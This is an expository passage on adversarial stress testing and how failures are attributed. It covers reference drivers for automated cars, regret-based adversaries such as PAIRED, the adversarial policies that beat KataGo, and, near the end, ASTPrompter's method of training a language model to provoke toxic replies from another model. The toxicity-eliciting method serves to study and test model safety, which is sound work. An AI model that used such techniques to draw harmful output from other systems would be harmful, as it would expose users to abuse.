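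If the old system is the reference, a defect that it shares with the new system won't count as the new system's failure. The ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on the coordination defect behind the three-aircraft failure described earlier, so TCAS presumably had it too. A differential search with TCAS as the baseline would get no reward for finding that defect.

Lee and colleagues don't hold the adversary strictly fixed either. The shared seed produces the same disturbances in both simulators only while the two systems behave alike. Once only one system gives an instruction, the pilots can fly differently under the same seed, so TCAS may sometimes avoid the failure partly because its pilots happened to turn another way.

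### The careful and competent driver

Regulators have written a reference driver into the rules for cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and keep oncoming traffic separate. The first version came into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

The regulation forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under an annex, a collision is preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in ahead, suddenly leaves the lane, or brakes suddenly. As *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains, the tester simulates the driver model in many scenarios and sorts them by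 whether the model crashes. The automated car should do at least as well as the model.

The annex contains two driver models, the first of which can only brake. In a cut-in, this driver notices the other vehicle when its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, and takes another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then increases over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

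The regulation doesn't apply this model to pedestrians, but we can apply it to the pedestrian example. At 12 m/s, the reference driver covers 13.8 m before the brakes act and about 27 m before stopping. The tested car, with its delay of 0.5 s, needs only 18 m. Suppose someone steps out 20 m ahead and the tested car doesn't brake at all, although it could have stopped with 2 m to spare. The reference driver would still have hit the pedestrian at about 10 m/s, so under the substitution test the collision wouldn't be attributed to the tested car.

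According to the regulation's annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards. The main text requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. That general duty is close to the avoidability criterion. A tester who uses only the substitution test will enforce only the minimum set by the reference driver.

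The second model is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas and colleagues proposed in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). They compared it with the two models in the original regulation and with RSS. In all three of those, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully once there is danger. Good drivers often ease off earlier so that no emergency arises, and the fuzzy model imitates this with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $P$, rises as it becomes harder to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The second, $K$, rises as a collision becomes imminent at the vehicles' present accelerations. With the parameters that Xiao and colleagues take from the regulation, the driver brakes at

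$$b = \begin{cases} 4P \ \text{m/s}^2 & \text{if } K = 0,\\ 4 + 2K \ \text{m/s}^2 & \text{if } K > 0, \end{cases}$$

after a delay of 0.75 s and a gradual build-up. If two cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear driver starts to ease off when the gap falls below about 40 m. At 30 m the model calls for about 2.2 m/s², and at 22 m for the full 4 m/s² of comfortable braking.

Mattas and colleagues found that far fewer scenarios count as unpreventable when the reference model includes anticipation, and that their model classified real traffic best of the four models. A more capable reference agent can prevent more failures, which leaves fewer that can be excused as unpreventable, so adding the model raised the standard for manufacturers.

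The verdict also depends on how the tester describes the scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that the regulation assumes specific parameters for each of its three situations without further consideration. The paper therefore compares how the driver models perform in recorded traffic scenarios and in the same scenarios reduced to parameters. A driver who reacts to a vehicle's first small drift may do worse if the simplified version leaves that drift out.

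### How CARS generates its collisions

Xiao and colleagues combined the substitution test with a trained adversary in a system called CARS, published in May 2026. Its first component chooses which vehicle should be the adversary. At every step, a classifier scores each vehicle near the tested car on 13 features, such as distance, closing speed and heading. A new vehicle takes over only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, so that a brief spike doesn't interrupt an attack. In validation scenes, the classifier ranked the labelled adversary first 83% of the time and in the top three 97.8% of the time. The adversary changed during 12% to 16% of runs.

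The second component is a *diffusion model* that generates the adversary's driving. This kind of neural network learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case two-second sequences of acceleration and turning. At each step the network outputs a mixture of eight bell curves, so it can represent several different actions a driver might take next, which a single bell curve tends to blur into an average. Xiao and colleagues first train the model on recorded traffic and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning to cause collisions.

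They describe this last stage as "attribution-aware" and say that they shape the reward against the reference driver. The printed reward is

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{progress}} + w_2 R_{\text{near}} + w_3 R_{\text{closing}} + R_{\text{hit}} - \lambda .$$

The adversary is rewarded for approaching the tested car along its direction of travel, for being close to it sideways, for closing that sideways gap, and for hitting it, with a small penalty $\lambda$ for time. The supplement defines the three approach terms, and none of them involves the reference driver. The paper describes $R_{\text{hit}}$ only as a bonus for a collision. As printed, the adversary therefore gets the same bonus for a collision that nobody could avoid as for one that any careful driver would avoid. Xiao and colleagues use the reference only afterwards, to classify the recorded collisions. This makes it a filter in the terms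 of the first section, whereas Lee and colleagues put the reference into the reward.

The most likely explanation for the high share of attributable collisions is that the adversary drives gently. Its hardest acceleration or braking in a run averages 2.3 m/s², compared with 6.1 m/s² for STRIVE, and a slow approach leaves a careful driver time to respond. Xiao and colleagues found support for this when they simplified the generator by replacing its eight bell curves with one. The adversary drove more violently, and the attributable share fell from 88.7% to 45.2%. If this explanation is right, the high share comes mainly from the model of ordinary driving and should be credited to the adversary's plausible behavior as much as to the reference driver.

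### Comparing the generators

The table gives the share of collisions that each reference driver would have avoided. The Japanese model is a reaction-time model from the same regulatory work, and SafeSim is an earlier generator that also uses a diffusion model. Bezier-CAT sends a vehicle along a smooth curve to intercept the tested car. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the adversary exceeds limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). Collision counts are approximate where they are derived from the supplement's counts of attributable collisions.

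| Generator | Collisions | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS | Steps beyond limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS with one bell curve | 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS, city traffic | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | about 470 | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 0% |
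| CARS, German roundabout | about 930 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 2.3% |

CARS has a large lead over the other generators, but some rows are based on little data. SafeSim's 44.8% is 13 collisions out of 29, so its true share could plausibly be from about 28% to 62%.

The comparison may also be unfair to STRIVE, which normally discards a crash if its solver can't find a way for the tested car to escape. Xiao and colleagues report applying the same checks to each method's collisions, but they don't say whether they kept this filter. If they left it out, their count includes crashes that STRIVE would have discarded. That can't explain most of the gap, because the solver found an escape for more than 80% of crashes in the original experiments. The larger cause is probably the difference between the two criteria, since STRIVE's solver can steer and is given every vehicle's future path, while the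 reference driver can only brake, and only after a delay. The tested cars may also have contributed to the gap.

The attributable share depends as much on the tested car as on the adversary. If the car drove exactly like the reference, the share would be zero for every generator, since the reference would fail in all the same runs. A poor driver raises the share. Of the 362 collisions that CARS caused and the fuzzy model avoided, 129 could have been avoided with only comfortable braking, which suggests that the tested planner was missing quite easy cases. The share stayed high when Xiao and colleagues substituted two other planners, at 87.8% and 86.0%, but it might fall with a more capable car.

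The three reference drivers often disagree. All three would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions in city traffic, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, about 98 collisions, the verdict depends on which driver the tester chose. Xiao and colleagues argue that testers should report such disagreements because they show which cases are borderline. I agree, especially because a manufacturer that chose the reference after seeing the results could cut the number of attributable collisions from 396 to 325. Where the drivers differ only in reaction time, a tester can avoid the choice by instead reporting the last moment when braking would have prevented the collision.

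### Putting the stand-in into a recording

To replay a collision, Xiao and colleagues keep the tested car on its recorded path and change only its speed. At each step, they take the recorded speed $v_{\text{rec}}(t)$ and subtract all the speed that the reference driver's braking has removed so far:

$$v(t) = \max\!\left(0,\; v_{\text{rec}}(t) - \sum_{s \le t} b(s)\,\Delta t\right).$$

This works if the tested car kept a steady speed. If it was already braking, the formula adds the reference driver's braking to the car's. In run (b), the car reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². If the reference driver does the same, the two decelerations add up to 12 m/s² in the replay, and the reference driver stops in 12 m, 2 m short of the pedestrian. The collision would then count against the car even though the reference driver is identical to it.

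The error reverses when the tested car was speeding up, because the stand-in then inherits the acceleration and brakes too weakly. How much either error changes the 88.7% depends on what the tested cars were doing before impact, and the code may handle this differently from the printed formula. Braking too hard also undermines the supplement's theorem that the attributable share is a lower bound on the avoidable share, because the proof requires the stand-in to drive within the car's physical limits and braking at 12 m/s² exceeds them.

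Because the stand-in starts from the recording, it also repeats mistakes that the reference driver would never make. In the earlier example of the car that brakes for a shadow, the driver in Xiao and colleagues' version of the fuzzy model does nothing about the vehicle behind, because it reacts only to a vehicle ahead. The replay therefore reproduces the recorded braking and the collision, and the collision is not attributed to the car. A full substitution, in which the reference drives from the start, would correctly attribute it to the car.

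The same check requires the other vehicle to be moving sideways towards the car, which makes sense for a cut-in. But as printed, it would stop the reference driver from braking for a vehicle that slows down straight ahead, which is one of the three situations in the regulation.

### An adversary that doesn't react

Even a careful replay is open to objection, because the adversary repeats moves it chose in response to the tested car, and the reference driver may be somewhere else.

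Replaying the adversary's recorded movements against the reference can make the reference look better than it is. Suppose someone runs across the road at 5 m/s and collides with a car 2 m wide. The runner is in the car's path for 0.4 s. A stand-in that is half a second behind the tested car, perhaps because it slowed for an earlier vehicle, passes safely behind the runner without reacting to them. The test attributes the collision to the tested car, but a runner aiming for the stand-in would have set off half a second later and hit it too.

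Replaying recorded traffic can also make the reference agent look worse. If the agent brakes early and properly, a vehicle behind it that repeats its recorded speed may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

Letting the adversary react to the reference would fix this, but it changes what the test measures. A replay tests whether the reference would have survived the same moves, whereas a live adversary tests whether the reference can be made to fail too, and a sufficiently free adversary can always make it fail. For example, if a pedestrian follows every car until they collide, the reference will also fail, so the collision can't be attributed to the system under test even if its car has no brakes. The differential search on aircraft is a compromise, because its disturbances can respond to the two simulators' states as they diverge, but the same seed drives both.

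For most tests of cars, I think replay is the better starting point if the tester repeats it with small changes in timing. A reference that avoids the collision across a range of arrival times probably drove better than the system under test, while one that avoids it only when it arrives half a second late was probably lucky. Xiao and colleagues repeated their experiment with seven random seeds, but that varies how the collisions arise, not the reference's timing within each one.

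### Conflicts that call for steering

The attributable share under the fuzzy model falls from 88.7% in city traffic to 57.5% on the roundabout. Xiao and colleagues link the fall to the shape of the road. Vehicles on a roundabout approach along curves and from the side, where braking resolves fewer conflicts, and their reference drivers can only brake. The other two reference drivers also avoided fewer collisions there, as we would expect if all three share this limitation.

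The fall could also mean that the adversary caused more truly unavoidable collisions on the roundabout. A reference driver that could steer would help separate the two explanations, and Xiao and colleagues list such drivers as future work. They recommend reading their results as claims about conflicts that a driver can resolve by braking.

The same gap exists within the regulation. The United Nations now permits a suitably equipped car to cross a lane marking in an emergency to avoid a collision, yet the first driver model in the annex can only brake. Suppose such a car stays in its lane and hits a vehicle it had ample room to steer around. If the distance was too short to stop, the reference driver would hit that vehicle too, so the test does not count the collision against the car, even though the car was equipped and permitted to steer around the vehicle.

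## Regret, and opponents that no sensible player would imitate

A reference driver who can only brake limits what a test can count against a car. To remove that limit, a tester can compare the system under test with the best performance possible in the same situation and measure how far it falls short. Decision theorists call the shortfall *regret*. If $\theta$ is the situation the adversary sets up, and $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the average score there of an agent with policy $\pi$, then

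$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U^*_\theta - U_\theta(\pi), \qquad U^*_\theta = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi').$$

When a run is deterministic and can only succeed (1) or fail (0), a failure has regret 1 if some course of action would have prevented it and 0 otherwise, which is the avoidability criterion. Regret extends this criterion to scores between 0 and 1, so regret can be used as a reward for the adversary.

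### Three mazes

Suppose an adversary builds mazes, and an agent scores up to 1 for reaching the goal, with a higher score for getting there sooner. A second agent, which we assume does as well as any agent could, tries the same mazes.

| Maze | Tested agent | Second agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the tested agent's score builds the walled-in maze, which tells the tester nothing about the agent. An adversary that maximises regret builds the hard one. The two rewards are closely related, because

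$$-U_\theta(\pi) = \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) - U^*_\theta .$$

Minimising the score rewards the adversary both for causing regret and for making the situation hard for everyone. Maximising regret removes the second reward.

Maximising regret gives the adversary a graded incentive to stay fair. Suppose that extra walls in the hard maze would lower the tested agent's score from 0.2 to 0.1, and the best possible score from 0.8 to 0.5. An adversary that minimises the agent's score would gain 0.1 by adding them, but one that maximises regret would lose 0.2, because regret would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. By contrast, FREA's largest feasible region treats all situations with an escape alike, however narrow the escape.

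### PAIRED

In most situations nobody knows the best attainable score. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it by training a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three agents together. The *protagonist* is the agent the developers want to improve, and the *antagonist* is the second agent. The adversary builds the mazes by placing the start, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. Both agents try each maze several times. If $R^A_i$ and $R^P_j$ are their scores over $M$ attempts each, the estimate of regret is

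$$\max_i R^A_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R^P_j ,$$

the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist both receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Lee and colleagues' differential search used a similar difference, but its second agent, TCAS, didn't learn.

If quicker solutions score more, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. In training, this gives the protagonist tasks just beyond its current ability, and they get harder as it improves. This would also help a tester, since a failure is easier to diagnose in a simple situation. But a system under test usually doesn't learn during the test, so the adversary could keep building the same maze. To prevent this, a tester would need to add something like the variety rewards that Corso and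 colleagues used.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed and the agents had never seen. Protagonists from PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and one called Maze in 18%. Agents whose adversary had minimised their score solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Each percentage is rough because it comes from 50 attempts by only five trained agents. The results are also only indirect evidence that PAIRED's mazes were fairer, because they measure the effects of training and we have to assume that an agent learns little from a goal it can't reach.

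Another experiment measured the adversary's effect more directly. The agent controlled a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and the adversary could twist its joints. Over the first 300 rounds of training, the experimenters gradually raised the limit on the adversary's force from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. From then on, the adversary that minimised the score kept the robot's reward at zero. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength but left the task feasible. To get the same result by limiting force, the experimenters would have had to choose the limit carefully.

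### A second agent that isn't good enough

PAIRED's adversary gets no reward for a maze that both agents fail, whether the goal is walled in or the antagonist is not good enough to reach it. Suppose both agents average 0.1 in a maze where 0.9 is possible. The true regret is 0.8, but the difference between the agents is zero, so the adversary has no incentive to build that maze. Because the antagonist's average can never exceed the best attainable one, comparing averages can understate regret but not overstate it. A large difference is therefore good evidence against the tested agent, but a small one may only show that both agents have the same weakness.

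This weakness proved serious in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021), which applied PAIRED to agents that fill in forms on websites. The adversary built the sites from 40 components, such as navigation bars, text boxes and shopping carts. The original PAIRED failed to learn. Early in training both agents did almost equally badly, so the estimated regret was close to zero and gave the adversary no guidance.

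Gur and colleagues changed the estimate to

$$\max(R^A, R^P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert R^A - R^P\rvert ,$$

so that whichever agent did better serves as the antagonist. They also added a term that encourages simpler websites while the agents are failing. With both changes, the agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on sites they hadn't trained on.

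This is a sensible fix for training two agents, but it would mislead a tester, who needs to keep the sign of the difference between the agents' performance. The right-hand side is the same whichever agent wins, so the adversary would be rewarded just as much for a website that the system under test handled well and the other agent failed as for the reverse.

### Regret that no agent can reduce

Even when regret is calculated exactly, an agent can have high regret because of something it had no way of knowing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm it is, and it scores 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. For any particular maze, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal, which scores 1. An agent that guesses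 averages 0, so its regret is 1, and more training can't lower it. The car facing a thousand pedestrians at the kerb had the same problem.

PAIRED's estimate has the same problem, even though its antagonist can't see the goal either. If both agents guess, and each tries the maze four times, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16. Its best score therefore averages 0.875, while the protagonist's average is 0, so the estimate counts the antagonist's luck as skill.

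During training, this stalls learning. Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, which score 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps building T-mazes, and the agent rarely practises the mazes it could learn to solve. A tester who used the same reward would get a report full of failures that were due to chance.

ReMiDi, the remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose, trains the agent in stages. It first trains the agent on the mazes with the highest regret until progress should have stopped. It then fixes the agent's behaviour for everything it might observe in those mazes, removes every maze that looks the same to the agent as one of them, and starts again with the rest. The agent retains its guarantee on the worst cases and keeps improving elsewhere.

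In one experiment, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary decided whether to reveal which one it was. A correct pull scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and both scores were multiplied by ten when the correct lever was hidden. Guessing a hidden lever scores about −9.7 on average, which gives a regret of 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the lever is revealed. An adversary that maximised regret therefore almost always hid the lever, and the agent trained against it failed even when the lever was revealed. The agent trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when it was revealed.

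Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to expose the problem, and they note that stalling has not been a major difficulty in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could do well in all of those mazes. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations are possible in a given set of situations, which a tester of a complicated system is unlikely to know.

### A Go victory that depended on the scoring rules

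Regret and plausibility can lead to opposite conclusions about a failure when the adversary plays badly. In 2020, Gleave and others trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoids in two-player contests. The humanoids performed below human level, so they may have lost only because they weren't very capable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried a similar attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

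In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Like any player, the adversary could only place a stone or pass. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's neural network.

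The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with look-ahead search switched off, where KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won by claiming one corner and scattering weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could easily have captured those stones, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

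Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting, and KataGo would have won by a wide margin. The match used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go because a program can apply them without any such agreement. Under these rules the stones stayed on the board, so the territory around them did not count for KataGo.

In the forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several Go players argued that KataGo had played correctly by the rules people use and had lost on a technicality. One critic claimed that KataGo had trained under different rules, which removed dead stones automatically, but he withdrew the claim after checking the definition. The training rules remove enemy stones only from areas that their owner could never lose, and KataGo had not yet made its areas that secure. One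 of the paper's authors replied that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input and had trained under the ones used in the match. According to the paper, the experimenters had also switched off KataGo's optional features for more human-like play.

Another participant accepted most of this but doubted that KataGo had had much chance to learn the point, since such positions may almost never occur in its training games. He compared KataGo to a tired driver on a road full of lifelike models of children, where one in a thousand is a real child. The driver may well hit a real child, but that wouldn't mean driving lessons should prepare people for such roads, because learners would spend less time on ordinary dangers.

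A little search can also defeat the attack. When KataGo examined eight positions before each move, the adversary won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% with its usual model, which needs less computation. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says eight positions is around the most search the attack can overcome. It also acknowledges that when KataGo predicts a win for itself, "in a way, it's right".

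Making the claim about KataGo specific resolves much of the disagreement. The games are good evidence that KataGo's network, without search, misjudges when it is safe to pass under the rules of the match, but no evidence that KataGo would lose to this opponent in normal use, with search and human scoring. The comparison with the driver is compatible with the first claim because it is an argument about whether the defect is worth repairing, and a developer can reasonably leave a real defect alone.

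### An attack that needed no technicality

To rule out wins of this kind, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves lay inside territory it could not lose. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The researchers trained a new adversary against the modified program, with about 14% of the computing used for KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness.

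The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unmodified KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

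Yet the adversary is a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The web page *Human games* notes that this test was flawed because the adversary predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. The researchers expect that it would have lost to him even with an accurate model of his play, because it does badly against versions of KataGo other than those it trained to beat.

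### Why the loss counts against KataGo

Someone who judged these games by plausibility alone would discard them. If each of 100 moves is a tenth as likely as the move an ordinary player would choose, the whole sequence is $10^{100}$ times less likely. An adversary whose reward penalized unlikely moves would probably never have found the attack.

The penalty for implausible behaviour makes sense for pedestrians because their strangest actions tend to leave the car with no good response. In Go, a bad move by one player helps the other, so the adversary's poor play made KataGo's task easier. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a good player should score nearly 1 against an opponent that novices can beat. KataGo scored 0.027, so the regret is close to its maximum.

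The novice's victory also rules out the explanation that the adversary is simply a stronger Go player than KataGo. Losing to a stronger player reveals no particular defect, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call the result an attack if they had merely trained a better Go player. They looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. In the substitution test, the reference agent is then an amateur who does worse than KataGo in almost all other games. KataGo failed to meet even this unusually low standard. The amateur also needed no hindsight, since both players can see the whole board.

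The choice of reference player matters here. Human players have used the same attack to beat other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so a tester who used one of those as the reference might have concluded that the tested program was not at fault for its loss.

An estimate of plausibility also goes out of date when opponents want to win. Before the attack became known, hardly anyone would have played like this. One of the researchers, an expert at Go, studied the adversary's games, learned to play the same way without a computer, and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. A model of human play fitted to older games would have given his moves a very low probability. This objection has much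 less force in the crosswalk tests, because a pedestrian gains nothing by copying the one who walked into a stopped car.

None of this justifies giving the adversary implausible powers. Wang and colleagues contrast their attack with one by Lan and others, who made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board. The altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Their own adversary reached every position through legal play, and KataGo was free to respond each time, so the blunders were KataGo's own.

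### Attempts to repair the defect

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. With this training, a version from May 2023 won all 50 of its games against the original adversary while searching only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

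*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program against each new adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a transformer. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed against each defence.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
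|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the separate adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games once the program searched 4,096 positions. Still, a developer who had retested each repaired program with only the old attack would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

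The "gift" attack causes a different failure. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking one back. In one game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by the 24th move because the adversary had opened so badly.

Tseng and colleagues call a program *human robust* if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. This standard compares the program with a reference agent on single mistakes instead of whole games, and none of the defended programs met it. The rings in the various attacks differ in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well, whereas a program that has learned to handle one version still loses to the next. A tester who counted each version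 as a new defect would therefore overstate how many defects KataGo has.

In the transformer experiment, the transformer lost a few games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, so the weakness isn't confined to convolutional networks. KataGo's developer had suggested that these networks learn to judge a group of stones by a local method that breaks down for large groups, but the transformer's losses indicate that this isn't the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that reason exactly as it does, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

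## Language models: which prompts make a fair test?

The adversary that beat KataGo could only make legal moves, and the simulated cars had to obey the laws of motion. An adversary that writes to a language model has no such limits, because a user can type anything. Feng and colleagues could use traffic recordings to count how often drivers change lanes, but almost every long message to a chatbot is unique, so testers can't count how often users send it. Few pedestrians deliberately step in front of cars, but some chatbot users are hostile and write strange messages on purpose.

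A language model usually picks its words at random, using probabilities it has calculated. The same prompt can therefore get a harmful reply once and an acceptable one the next time, so each prompt has a failure rate.

### Stress testing with prompts

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to prompts. They objected that earlier automated searches provoked toxic text with prompts that were often nonsensical and so unlikely to come up in normal use.

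In their decision problem, the state is the conversation so far, which starts with an inoffensive Reddit comment. The adversary, also a language model, adds a passage, and the system under test continues from there. An attack lasts three of these turns, and only the adversary learns. A program called Detoxify scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1.

The search also needs a measure of how likely a passage is. A language model can supply one, because it gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). *Perplexity* summarises these probabilities for a passage of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that follows the conversation $s$:

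$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid s, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model assigns the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the model gave the passage's tokens high probabilities.

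Write $T$ for the toxicity score, $a$ for the adversary's passage and $s'$ for the reply. The adversary's reward is

$$R = \alpha\,T(s') + \zeta\,T(a, s') - \gamma \log \text{PPL}(a).$$

The first term scores the reply alone and the second scores the passage and reply together. The third penalizes unlikely passages, using probabilities from the system under test.

The original stress-testing reward summed log-likelihoods over a whole run, but this one averages them over tokens. Summing would let the adversary raise its reward just by writing less, but averaging can give a 30-token passage the same penalty as a three-token one, even though at a perplexity of 4 the longer passage is about $10^{16}$ times less likely. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single unlikely token. In a passage of 100 tokens, a token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by at most about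 15%.

Training works with pairs. The adversary writes two passages for the same conversation, the system under test continues both, and the reward decides which passage was better. A method called Identity Preference Optimization then makes the better passage $y^+$ more likely relative to the worse one $y^-$. It compares the adversary's probabilities $p_\theta$ with those of the model it started from, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

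$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 .$$

The loss is lowest when $h$ reaches the target $1/(2\beta)$, so the adversary gains nothing by moving further from ordinary language. The updated adversary then writes new pairs.

Toxic replies are too rare at first to teach the adversary much. Hardy and colleagues therefore replaced about half the pairs with examples from a public collection of prompts known to elicit toxic text. They cut each prompt in two and treated the real second half as better than what the adversary had written.

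### Who wrote the toxic text?

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model that continues text and was not trained to refuse anything, so the figures are of historical interest. Each row of the table comes from at most one training run, and the perplexities are converted from the paper's average logarithms.

| Adversary | Perplexity of its passages | Reply toxic | Passage and reply toxic together |
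|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 22 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate the known prompts | 57 | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| Prompts that people wrote | 85 | 4.3% | 11.5% |
| ASTPrompter | 22 | 33.3% | 85.9% |
| ASTPrompter without the likelihood term | 53 | 74.9% | 93.4% |

ASTPrompter provoked about twelve times as many toxic replies as the untrained model, with passages that were almost as likely. Removing the likelihood term more than doubled the number of toxic replies but made the passages less likely.

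The last two columns make it hard to attribute toxicity to the model under test. In at least 52.6% of turns, the passage and reply were toxic together while the reply alone was not. Hardy and colleagues included the combined score to catch exchanges that are toxic even though the passage and reply are each harmless alone. But the combined score also rises when the adversary writes the abuse itself, whatever the reply.

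They also removed the terms one at a time. Without the reward for toxic replies, 29.1% of replies were still toxic, but without the combined reward only 4.5% were, barely more than for the untrained model. They argue that toxic replies are so rare that an adversary with no reward for its own toxicity can't find out how to provoke them. That may well be right, but it means the adversary mostly learned to provoke toxic text by writing some first, which they list as a limitation.

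A GPT-2 model that continues an abusive passage with more abuse is doing what it was trained to do. In the turns where only the combined text was toxic, the model may have done nothing wrong.

A revised version of the paper tested a more recent model, Llama-3.1 8B. The model's unsafe text was often implicit, without slurs or swearing, so a search for offensive words would often have missed it.

### Fluent text and real requests

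ASTPrompter's likelihood term measures how likely the system under test is to write a passage, which is a poor substitute for how likely a user is to write it. In the table, prompts written by people have nearly four times the perplexity of the adversary's prompts, so this measure rates them as less plausible.

Hardy and colleagues point out that fluency differs from likelihood, and neither shows whether anyone would make the request. For example, "Please rank the moons of Jupiter by how rude they are" is fluent, but hardly anybody will ever send it, while people often send clumsy, misspelt requests for help with a computer program.

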